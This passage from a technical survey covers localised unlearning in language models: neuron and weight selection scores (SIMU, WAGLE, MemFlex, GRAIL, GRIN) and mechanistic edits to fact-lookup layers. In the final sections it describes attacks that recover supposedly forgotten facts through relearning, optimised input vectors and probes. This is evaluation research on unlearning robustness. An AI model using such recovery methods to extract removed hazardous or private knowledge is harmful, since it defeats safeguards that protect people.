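*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) adapts DEPN's score to models that generate text. It turns each question and answer in the forget set into a series of next-token predictions, scores the neurons on all of them, and selects every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest score in its layer. It then trains the selected neurons with gradient difference instead of switching them off. The optimiser is Sophia, which divides each step by an estimate of the loss's curvature.

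SIMU counts 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama 2 7B, which is the number of values that a feed-forward block outputs. Its "neurons" are therefore different from the hidden units that Dai and colleagues scored. Every hidden unit can contribute to each output value, so selecting one output value does not isolate a single value vector.

The published formula also appears to have the wrong sign. DEPN uses gradients of the log-probability, while SIMU uses gradients of the loss, which is the negative of the log-probability. By completeness, a SIMU score approximates the loss with the neuron on minus the loss with it off, which is negative for a neuron that makes the answer more likely. Since the selection rule keeps the highest scores, code that followed the formula exactly would select the neurons that most reduce the probability of the answers the model is supposed to forget.

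Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with the same objective and optimiser without a neuron mask. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | Before unlearning | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| | No neuron mask | 10.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| | SIMU | 20.0 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
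| OLMo 1B | Before unlearning | 77.5 | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| | No neuron mask | 22.8 | 78.0 | 38.5 |
| | SIMU | 10.3 | 75.5 | 42.7 |

On Llama, SIMU preserved more of the knowledge it was meant to keep but forgot less of the rest, and the paper's overall score rose only slightly, from 0.7957 to 0.7963. Llama's overall score rose more on LUME, a second benchmark that includes invented personal details and stories, from 0.607 to 0.659.

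The choice of neurons probably does not explain these gains. On TOFU, the mask selected 0.6% of the neurons in Llama but 90% of those in OLMo, the smaller model, so it hardly restricted training in OLMo. SIMU also leaves the attention layers trainable, and in Llama 2 7B these contain about two billion weights, compared with roughly eight million feeding the selected neurons. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a random mask. They tried excluding neurons that also mattered to the retain set, and this slightly worsened the results on retained knowledge.

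SIMU's answers also didn't resemble those of a model that had never seen the data. Asked when a certain person died, the unlearned OLMo repeated "16" over and over. A retrained model would probably have given a fluent but wrong guess. When OLMo was unlearned without the neuron mask, it repeated the word "his" instead.

### Separate scores for text and images

Models that accept both images and text may reveal the same fact in response to either. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that scoring neurons separately ignores how information passes from layer to layer. Their method, MIP-Editor, builds a chain of neurons through the network layer by layer, each time adding the neuron that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen.

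For text, the joint score adds up gradients as the activations of all the neurons in the chain rise from zero. For images, MIP-Editor squares the gradients of the log-likelihood before adding them up, and Li and colleagues call the result a Fisher score. This score measures sensitivity to activations along a path, whereas the Fisher information used in Selective Synaptic Dampening measures sensitivity to weights. Squaring the gradients loses completeness and discards their signs, so a neuron that makes the answer less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

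The method sets the selected neurons to zero and then trains only those neurons. It combines a version of RMU, the random-vector objective, with ordinary training on the retain set. Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with three billion weights, using 5% of the samples in the MLLMU-Bench benchmark as the forget set. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Version | Forget, with image | Retain, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, text only |
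|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 39.2 | 37.7 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| MIP-Editor | 4.8 | 58.2 | 9.6 | 36.8 |
| Neurons set to zero, no RMU | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 52.1 |
| RMU on the whole model | 8.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Neurons chosen by activation | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Switching off the selected neurons did not make the model forget the image questions. Training with RMU caused most of the forgetting, and restricting it to the selected neurons preserved far more knowledge than applying it to the whole model. When neurons were chosen by a simpler activation score, performance collapsed on both sets, which suggests that the choice of neurons mattered. But Li and colleagues' main experiments do not test a random selection with the same number of neurons in each layer.

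MIP-Editor also raised accuracy on the retained image questions to 20 points above the original model's. It trains on the retain set, so these results reflect both preserving old knowledge and learning the benchmark better. On CLEAR, another benchmark, the same model's accuracy on image questions fell from 72% to 3% for the forget set and from 73% to 24% for the retain set.

### Looking for planted neurons

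None of these unlearning experiments shows directly whether integrated gradients finds the right neurons, because nobody knows where the model stored the information. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this by storing information in known places. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether a localisation method could identify the neurons corresponding to those vectors.

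They compared integrated gradients with four other scores. Zero-out switches off each neuron in turn and measures the rise in loss. The activation score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on making networks smaller. Both learn a mask over all the neurons at once to find a small set that still lets the model reproduce the text. Hard Concrete also pushes the mask's values toward 0 or 1, since the final selection must either keep a neuron or drop it.

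The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found. Each method could select as large a share of neurons as the experimenters had planted. The last column gives the time to score one passage in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in the study.

| Method | GPT-2 124M, 1% planted | Pythia 2.8B, 1% planted | Pythia 2.8B, 0.1% planted | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 1 minute |
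| Slimming | 48.1 | 37.0 | 48.3 | 12 seconds |
| Zero-out | 24.9 | 10.6 | 16.5 | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 43 minutes |
| Activation | 3.0 | 7.8 | 21.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | – |

Integrated gradients did much better than chance, but it missed more than four fifths of the planted neurons in Pythia 2.8B. The learned masks found about three times as many in less time. When the planted set was small, even the activation score, which uses no gradients, found more of them than integrated gradients did in both Pythia models. Chang and colleagues tried between 20 and 300 integration steps and saw no improvement beyond 20.

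Chang and colleagues calculated integrated gradients by moving all the activations in a layer together, so each gradient calculation covered thousands of neurons. Zero-out needs a separate run for each of the about half a million neurons in Pythia 6.9B. They think the learned masks did better because, unlike the other methods, they consider many neurons at once. Moving a layer's activations together partly does this, but it scales every neuron by the same factor and never tests a small subset.

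One weakness of the test is that training a value vector doesn't guarantee that the model relies on it, so some of the "missed" neurons may have played little part in storing the sentence. This matters less when the planted set is small, because the model then needs most of it. Boglioni and colleagues later used planted knowledge to evaluate complete unlearning methods.

### Switching off neurons for memorised text

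Chang and colleagues' second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, including poems, software licences and the digits of pi. For each passage, they switched off the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the first, then measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted. They also took this measurement on the other memorised passages to see whether the damage spread.

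Like resetting weights in an image classifier, switching neurons off tests the selection more strictly than training does.

The table gives the change in accuracy on Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points, first for the target passage and then for the others.

| Method | 0.1% of neurons off | 0.5% of neurons off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | −29.2 / −3.8 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
| Slimming | −24.1 / −4.2 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
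| Integrated gradients | −16.9 / −2.3 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
| Activation | −11.5 / −2.5 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random | −0.1 / −0.1 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

Integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages among the four scores, but it also removed much less of the target than the learned masks did. When the amount of forgetting is similar, neither integrated gradients nor Hard Concrete is clearly more selective. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of the neurons and integrated gradients with 0.5% both lowered accuracy on the target by about 30 points, and Hard Concrete did slightly less damage to other passages. In the same comparison on Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients did less damage, lowering accuracy on other passages by 2.1 points, against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

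Random neurons had almost no effect here, but accounted for more than half of DEPN's success. The experiments differ in too many ways for the cause to be clear. For example, BERT had learned the phone numbers by fine-tuning, and exposure measures a number's exact rank, which may change long before the model stops predicting the right tokens.

Zero-out measures the exact effect of switching off one neuron, yet on Pythia 2.8B it removed less of the target than integrated gradients at both sizes. Effects measured one neuron at a time do not simply add up, as the example with two duplicate neurons showed. This limits DEPN too, because it scores neurons individually but switches off hundreds together.

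Chang and colleagues also tested whether the memory of a passage is stored in one layer. In GPT2-XL, switching off a fixed number of neurons spread over 47 layers removed much more of the target passage than switching off the same number in a single layer. The bottom layer was an exception, but switching off neurons there damaged all the passages. When Chang and colleagues ranked all the neurons together to find planted sentences, every score favoured the lower layers and found fewer of the planted neurons than it did with a fixed quota per layer. In BERT, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found most of their privacy neurons in the top three of 12 layers.

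The damage to other passages often fell on similar ones. Removing one postal address from GPT2-XL often harmed other addresses, and removing a poem could harm quotations from Shakespeare or the Bible. The scores also picked out some of the same neurons for the order of the planets and the order of the zodiac signs. The methods may have failed to find the neurons specific to each passage, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, no selection of whole neurons could remove one passage without affecting related ones.

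## WAGLE: weighing forget gradients against retain gradients

A weight with a high forget score may matter just as much to knowledge the model should keep. Weight A in the three-weight example was like this, and language models seem to have many such weights. In *GRAIL*, Kim and Han (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B on questions about invented authors and copyrighted books, some to forget and some to retain. For each group of questions, they found the 10% of adapter weights with the largest gradients. Within a subject, the forget and retain selections shared up to about 76% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

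Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, therefore combine the forget and retain gradients in a single score.

### Deriving the score

Suppose someone rescales one weight and then retrains the model to do as well as possible on the retain set. WAGLE's score estimates how much the forget loss $\ell_f$ would change. Let $\epsilon$ be a list of multipliers, one for each weight and all equal to 1 in the original model. The inner problem finds the best weights for the retain loss $\ell_r$, and the outer one measures the effect on forgetting:

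$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon \odot \theta), \qquad \Delta(\epsilon) = \ell_f(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta^*(1))$$

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model once per weight, so Jia and colleagues estimate it from gradients. The value that the model actually uses for weight $i$ is $\epsilon_i \theta_i^*(\epsilon)$. Near $\epsilon_i = 1$, this value changes at the rate

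$$\theta_i + \frac{d\theta_i^*}{d\epsilon_i}$$

where the first part is the rescaling itself and the second is the response of the retraining. At a minimum the gradient of the retain loss is zero, and $\theta^*$ has to move so that it stays zero as $\epsilon_i$ changes. Jia and colleagues assume that the retain loss has the same curvature $\gamma$ for every weight and no interactions between weights. They then estimate the response as $-g^r_i/\gamma$, where $g^r_i$ is the retain gradient. Multiplying the total rate by the forget gradient $g^f_i$ gives the score:

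$$S_i = \theta_i\, g^f_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_i\, g^f_i$$

The first term is weight times gradient, as in Deletion by Example Localization. The second brings in the retain set.

The derivation of $S_i$ is loose in two places, so it is safer to treat the score as a heuristic and judge it by its results. First, retraining can undo any rescaling of a weight except setting it to zero. If a weight is doubled, for example, retraining halves it. An exact solution to the two-level problem would therefore give every weight a score of zero. The published score avoids this because its estimate of the response leaves out a term, equal to $-\theta_i$, that would cancel the first part of the rate. Second, the score describes small changes to a weight, not its removal. Jia and colleagues drop a further term that is negligible for small changes, but when a weight is set to zero, that term exactly cancels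 the retain term and leaves only weight times gradient.

### When the second term changes the ranking

Take two weights with the same forget gradient and set $\gamma$ to 1.

| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first term alone ranks A above B, but the full score ranks B first, as intended, because A matters more to the retain set.

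But WAGLE ranks weights by the magnitude of the score, so it can also select a weight because its second term is large. With $\gamma = 0.1$, A scores −7 and B scores −0.2, so A ranks first again. A also ranks first at $\gamma = 1$ if its retain gradient is −0.4, because its score rises to 1.8.

The published settings make this a practical problem. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10⁻⁶. With that value, the second term is larger for a weight of 0.02 whenever the retain gradient exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the gradients of a seven-billion-weight model had a combined norm of 0.1, a typical one would be about 10⁻⁶, well above that threshold. The score would then be close to the product of the two gradients, which favours weights that matter to both sets. In the three-weight example, this product ranks A first, B second and C last, the reverse of the ranking by ratio.

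For two other tasks, forgetting the Harry Potter books and reducing toxic output, WAGLE sets $\gamma$ to 10⁴ and 10⁶, which makes the second term negligible and leaves weight times gradient. Its rationale is that $\gamma$ should be small when the retain set resembles the training data and large otherwise. On TOFU, forgetting did improve as $\gamma$ fell, but probably not because the score was protecting shared weights.

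### The mask and its results

WAGLE lets the highest-ranked weights change and freezes the rest. Computing this mask for Llama 2 7B takes about four minutes, and the unlearning takes 30 minutes. Jia and colleagues combined WAGLE with gradient difference, NPO and preference optimisation (PO), which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with refusals such as "I haven't learned about that topic."

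The mask works best when 80% to 95% of the weights can change, so in practice WAGLE chooses a small part of the model to freeze. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*: three unlearning methods became less effective on Llama 3.1 8B as pruning fixed more of its weights at zero, leaving fewer to change. To remedy this, they select the surviving weights in each layer by squared gradients on the forget set alone.

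The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for removing 10% of the authors in TOFU. Each cell gives average forgetting, then average utility, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.24 for forgetting and 0.90 for utility.

| Weights trained | Gradient difference | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.89 |
| Random mask | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.88 |
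| Chosen by weight size | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.27 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.47 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.32 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.87 |
| WAGLE | 0.53 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

WAGLE had the highest forgetting score under each objective, but it beat training all the weights by at most 0.02. With gradient difference, the gain came entirely from one of the four forgetting measures, a modified forget quality that rose from 0.43 to 0.53. Unlike the original measure, the modified one is higher when a model behaves differently on the forget set than on the retain set, so a damaged model can score well. NPO scored a perfect 1.0 on it with and without WAGLE, even though in the paper's sample answers both versions responded to a forget-set question with garbled characters.

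The best evidence for WAGLE's choice of weights is its utility under NPO, 0.62 against 0.42 for a random mask. However, the random mask also did worse than training all the weights, which is odd for a control that only freezes some of them. Jia and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method, so the runs may have differed in how much they changed the model. LoRA adapters kept more utility than WAGLE and forgot slightly less.

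On WMDP, the gains over training all the weights were larger. With gradient difference, the model trained with WAGLE scored 55% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 45% for the model trained without a mask. The WAGLE model also got more of the hazardous questions wrong. With NPO, the MMLU scores were 50% and 38%. But these experiments had no random mask for comparison, so much of the benefit might have come from freezing some of the weights, regardless of which ones. Lee and colleagues later compared WAGLE and MemFlex, a related method, with random selection in more controlled experiments.

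*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) reports similar gains over training every weight, using a newer score. In its tests on TOFU, selecting weights for gradient difference raised utility by 4% on average and nearly halved the running time.

### MemFlex: modules where the gradients diverge

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowUnDo, a benchmark in which a model must forget some facts about a subject and retain others. For example, it should forget an invented author's home address but retain the author's awards. The paper's method, MemFlex, selects whole modules. To do this, it replaces each correct answer with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages over five such replacements. Using random answers gives a large gradient even when the model has learned the correct answer well.

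MemFlex then compares the directions of a module's forget and retain gradients:

$$\cos(g^f, g^r) = \frac{g^f \cdot g^r}{\lVert g^f \rVert \, \lVert g^r \rVert}$$

MemFlex trains the module only if this cosine is below one threshold and the size of the forget gradient is above another. A small step along $g^f$ changes the retain loss in proportion to $g^f \cdot g^r$, so raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss if the two gradients point the same way, but has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles. The test is only approximate, because MemFlex measures gradients toward random answers and then unlearns by gradient ascent on the real ones.

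When tested on facts about invented authors, Llama 2 7B forgot 90% of what it should forget and kept 66% of what it should keep after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained facts. With MemFlex, it forgot 83% and kept 82%. On copyrighted books, the model forgot nearly everything it should with either method, but it kept 80% of the retained knowledge with MemFlex and 64% with the other method. Tian and colleagues compared MemFlex with methods that train every module, not with a random choice of modules. They had also taught the model the invented facts through LoRA adapters and then edited those adapters, so the search started in roughly the right place. Boglioni and colleagues later tested MemFlex on knowledge planted in specific weights.

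### GRAIL: freezing the overlap

Kim and Han argue that modules are too coarse because forget and retain knowledge overlap within them. GRAIL takes gradients toward random answers, as MemFlex does, but scores each weight by its average gradient magnitude. In every layer, it finds the top weights for four sets of questions: privacy to forget, privacy to retain, copyright to forget and copyright to retain. It freezes a weight that ranks in the top 10% for both a forget set and a retain set, or in the top 20% for both retain sets. These thresholds leave at least 60% of each layer trainable, including weights that matter to none of the four sets.

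The table gives the percentages of facts forgotten and retained when Llama 2 7B had to unlearn both subjects together.

| Method | Privacy: forgotten / retained | Copyright: forgotten / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 97.3 / 59.6 | 99.8 / 77.7 |
| MemFlex | 94.4 / 72.8 | 98.2 / 89.0 |
| GRAIL without freezing | 94.2 / 75.2 | 100.0 / 78.1 |
| GRAIL | 90.7 / 85.3 | 98.8 / 93.9 |

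Freezing the overlap raised retention by 10 points for privacy and 16 for copyright, but reduced forgetting on privacy by 3.5 points. Kim and Han did not freeze an equal number of random weights as a control. Other settings clearly mattered too, because GRAIL without freezing retained 16 points more of the privacy facts than the baseline in the first row, even though both combine gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

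Forget and retain gradients may overlap so much simply because a gradient toward a random answer partly measures how easily a weight can disrupt any answer. Weights that can easily do so would rank highly for every set of questions.

### Dividing by the retain gradient

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, use the ratio

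$$\frac{|g^f_i|}{|g^r_i| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fifth percentile of the retain gradients' magnitudes. This constant limits the score of a weight whose retain gradient happens to be almost zero. In the three-weight example, a constant of 0.001 would be enough to put B ahead of C.

Their full method, GRIN, also adds random noise to the selected weights before unlearning. A well-trained model has small gradients on both the forget and retain sets, and the noise is meant to enlarge them so that training can progress. The next table shows their results for unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors with preference optimisation, measured as the percentage of key facts that appeared in the model's answers.

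| Weights trained | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| All | 2.7 | 87.0 |
| Random mask | 2.7 | 86.6 |
| Largest forget gradients | 3.4 | 88.5 |
| WAGLE | 3.6 | 91.3 |
| Gradient ratio | 1.6 | 93.3 |
| Gradient ratio with noise (GRIN) | 1.5 | 93.3 |

Here the ratio beat a random mask by almost seven points on retained facts, and the noise added almost nothing. The advantage did not carry over to other settings. With gradient difference, GRIN retained 78% of the key facts, compared with 61% for a random mask, but it also left 58% of the unwanted ones, compared with 40%. Also with gradient difference, GRIN and training all the weights both gave 25.2% accuracy on WMDP's hazardous cybersecurity questions and 58.0% on MMLU. For 5% of the TOFU authors, the paper lists the same ten utility figures for GRIN and the random mask, which is either a copying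 error or a sign that the choice made no difference.

The scores also differ in where they place edits. WAGLE selected more weights from the early and middle layers of Llama 2, while the gradient ratio selected weights fairly evenly from all layers. Both selected more from feed-forward blocks, but this does not confirm that the unwanted facts are stored there. Boglioni and colleagues point out that testing one attribution method against another measures only whether the two agree.

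### What the scores assume

These methods estimate the effect of changing each weight, or each module, separately. WAGLE does so explicitly, modelling the retain loss with the same curvature $\gamma$ for every weight and no interactions between weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra criticise WAGLE for treating weights independently, but their ratio also uses only a weight's own two gradients. MemFlex's cosine combines all the weights in a module, but it still scores each module separately.

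Suppose the retain loss is $(w_1 - w_2)^2$ and both weights start at 0. Both retain gradients are zero, so neither weight seems to matter to the retain set. Raising both weights by 1 leaves the loss at 0, but raising only one increases it to 1. If the mask selects $w_1$ and freezes $w_2$, the two can no longer move together, and any change to $w_1$ increases the retain loss. A score that treats the weights separately does not account for this interaction.

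The other assumption is that gradients measured before unlearning still indicate the right weights once training has begun. Answers that the model already predicts well add little to the ordinary gradient. An answer with a probability of 0.99 contributes roughly a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5. Once unlearning has lowered both to 0.1, they contribute equally, but the mask still mostly reflects the answer that started at 0.5. Using random answers, as MemFlex and GRAIL do, reduces this imbalance. GRIN adds its noise after choosing the mask, so the noise doesn't correct it.

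Scores computed from the original model can go out of date when unlearning requests arrive one after another. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove five groups of TOFU authors in turn, and found that the model had already partly forgotten the later groups before it was trained to forget them. Their own method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted data, adjusts the mask as the copy learns, and then subtracts the change from the original weights. It kept more than 95% of the model's utility.

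*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compares the forget and retain gradients during training, instead of using a fixed mask, and blocks any part of an update that opposes the retain gradient. On WMDP, this method preserved more general knowledge than competing methods at a similar level of forgetting. The comparison stays up to date as the weights change, but the method must compute the two gradients separately throughout training, while a mask needs them only once.

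## Mechanistic unlearning: editing the layers where facts are looked up

The scores described so far rank weights by how much they affect a loss or an output, regardless of the weights' function. Guo and colleagues argue that function matters. A language model first retrieves a fact and then turns it into an answer, and they report that unlearning is harder to get around when it changes the layers that retrieve the fact. Their experiments are the strongest published evidence that the location of an edit affects its robustness.

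### Retrieving a fact and writing it out

When a model reads the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", its early feed-forward layers add facts about James, including his sport, to the activations at his name, according to the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Later, attention heads carry the sport to the last token, where they and some late feed-forward layers turn it into the word "basketball". Guo and colleagues call the early stage fact lookup and the late stage attribute extraction.

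Editing the late components that produce the output may stop the model from writing "basketball" after this prompt. But the sport is still present in the activations at the name, and the model may use it through another route when the question has a different format. Editing the lookup layers should keep the sport out of those activations, so that the model can't use it whatever the question's format.

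### How to find each kind of component

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, scrambles the subject's name with noise, restores one component's activation from an undisturbed run, and measures how much of the correct answer returns. Activation patching usually works in the opposite direction. It replaces one activation in a normal run with the activation from another prompt, such as one about a baseball player. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of component $n$ on an output measure $L$ as

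$$I(n) = L\left(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\right) - L(x)$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is the other one. Each component needs its own run of the model. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation:

$$\hat I(n) = \left(n(x') - n(x)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}$$

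This is activation times gradient again, except that the baseline comes from another prompt instead of being zero.

These methods all measure a component's effect on the final answer. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues instead trained a probe on each layer's activations to predict an athlete's sport, and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

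Such a probe needs a small set of possible answers. For general facts, they used path patching, which corrupts only the connection between two chosen components. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that affect it through those components. In Gemma-2-9B, these were layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

### What the experiments compared

The sports data covers 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. CounterFact, the second dataset, contains general facts, and Guo and colleagues kept only those whose correct answer had a probability above 50%. In most runs they replaced a fact with a false one. In others they removed it by minimising

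$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[-\log(1 - p)] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[\ell]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and the last two terms are the ordinary training loss on retained facts and on general text. The push from the first term is proportional to $p$, so it fades as the model forgets, as it does in NPO.

They trained only the lookup layers, only the components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, or only random components, with the same number of trainable weights in each case. They also tried training all the feed-forward layers or the whole model.

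### Changing the format of the question

The table shows the results of removing the sport of every basketball player from Gemma-7B. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers about basketball players held out of the unlearning data, so lower is better. "Other athletes" gives accuracy on the retained facts.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
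|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The edit guided by attribution patching looked perfect under the original prompt but failed on most multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model avoided this failure almost as well as training the lookup layers did. Training random components did not make the model forget the facts in the first place, so that result provides little evidence about robustness.

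The score of 11% is below the 25% expected from a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses among four sports. "Basketball" was the answer to every question in the forget set and to none in the retain set, so a model could do well by learning never to choose that word.

CounterFact mostly prevents this shortcut because its facts have many different answers. The next table shows results for replacing 16 facts in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy under the original prompt fell to zero whichever set of components was edited. "Neighbouring facts" are similar facts that should not change, and the values in the last two columns should stay high.

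| Components trained | Multiple choice | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts | Other facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup layers | 29.5 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 96.5 |
| Causal tracing | 48.1 | 3.2 | 73.6 | 97.3 |
| Attribution patching | 94.4 | 28.6 | 68.1 | 97.4 |
| Random | 65.1 | 15.9 | 75.7 | 97.9 |
| All feed-forward layers | 39.0 | 8.3 | 72.5 | 92.7 |
| Whole model | 41.1 | 10.4 | 74.6 | 92.0 |

Editing the lookup layers again worked best on multiple choice, bringing accuracy close to the guessing rate. But its lead over editing all the feed-forward layers was only about one and a half of the 16 facts. On paraphrases, editing the layers chosen by causal tracing worked equally well.

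These tables come from the first version of the paper. For the published version, Guo and colleagues used all three models and up to 64 facts. When they assigned individual athletes a false sport, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than editing anywhere else. When they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, which layers they edited made little difference on most measures.

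The evidence that editing only the lookup layers causes fewer side effects is weaker. When Guo and colleagues edited facts about 16 athletes in Gemma-7B, accuracy on other athletes was 97% after training the lookup layers and 89% after training the whole model. Both runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was probably too high for training the whole model. In a later search on 16 CounterFact facts, whole-model training at that rate kept 89.2% of the other facts. At half the rate it kept 98.8%, slightly more than the 98.0% kept when training the lookup layers.

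### Relearning and probing

Guo and colleagues tested whether the facts would return by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asking about the other half. Models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the models edited at the lookup layers had probably kept many of their false answers.

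An appendix reports that editing the whole model, all the feed-forward layers or the random selections was "competitive" with editing the lookup layers in this test. The result is therefore strong evidence against editing output components, but only weak evidence that editing the lookup layers is better than not localising. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

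Another attack left the weights unchanged and optimised extra input vectors to draw out the true answers. It mostly failed, but on athletes in Gemma-2-9B it recovered over 60% of the facts after edits guided by the output-tracing methods. It recovered less than 40% after edits to the lookup layers, all the feed-forward layers or the whole model.

Probes for knowledge remaining inside the models showed a similar pattern. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify an athlete's original sport almost every time. After edits to the lookup layers, the probe was much less accurate. In Gemma-2-9B, however, editing random feed-forward layers or the whole model gave results close to those from editing the lookup layers.

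Depth alone explains part of the difference. An edit to layer 20 cannot affect the activations at layer 10, so a probe there works exactly as well as before. The probe's continued success is good evidence that a late edit suppresses a fact without erasing it, but any sufficiently disruptive early edit might make the probe fail. Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers for athletes, so these results are not an independent check on that choice.

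### Why attribution patching points to late layers

Guo and colleagues found that attribution patching gave higher scores to late feed-forward layers in all three models. They suggest that the method favours output components because many facts pass through them, while lookup is spread over several layers.

For example, suppose five lookup layers each add 1 to a signal $h$, and one output component writes $\min(h, 3)$. With all five layers working, $h$ is 5 and the output is 3. Switching off one lookup layer leaves the output at 3, so the layer's measured effect and gradient are both zero. Switching off the output component reduces the output to zero, but so does switching off all five lookup layers together. Exact measurements therefore have the same bias as gradients if they test one component at a time.

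Gradients add errors of their own. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components when an attention weight is on a flat part of its curve, or when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approximate the error by

$$I(n) - \hat I(n) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the component itself. Lookup layers have more of the network after them, so their estimates may well be worse. But an error can raise a score as well as lower it, so this would not by itself push them down the ranking.

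Both the focus on outputs and the gradient approximation seem to contribute to missing the lookup layers. Causal tracing does not use gradients, but it still found only some of these layers. For athletes in Gemma-7B, it also favoured late layers. For CounterFact facts, the weight counts suggest that it selected the equivalent of four of the 11 lookup layers and three of the ten output feed-forward layers. Attribution patching selected one lookup layer and six output layers. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation too, since accuracy on the replaced facts fell from 94% with one lookup layer to 48% with four and 30% with all 11.

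Guo and colleagues also claim that edits guided by output tracing mostly change the output mechanism. As evidence, they trained masks that set weights to zero. With attribution patching, the mask removed nearly equal shares of all output feed-forward weights (0.14%) and all lookup weights (0.12%). Only one lookup layer was open to change, so that layer lost about 1.3% of its weights, while the available output layers lost 0.24%. The output attention heads lost 0.6%, more than the output feed-forward layers, but they contain few weights.

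The bias also does not affect every gradient score, since WAGLE's score favoured early and middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

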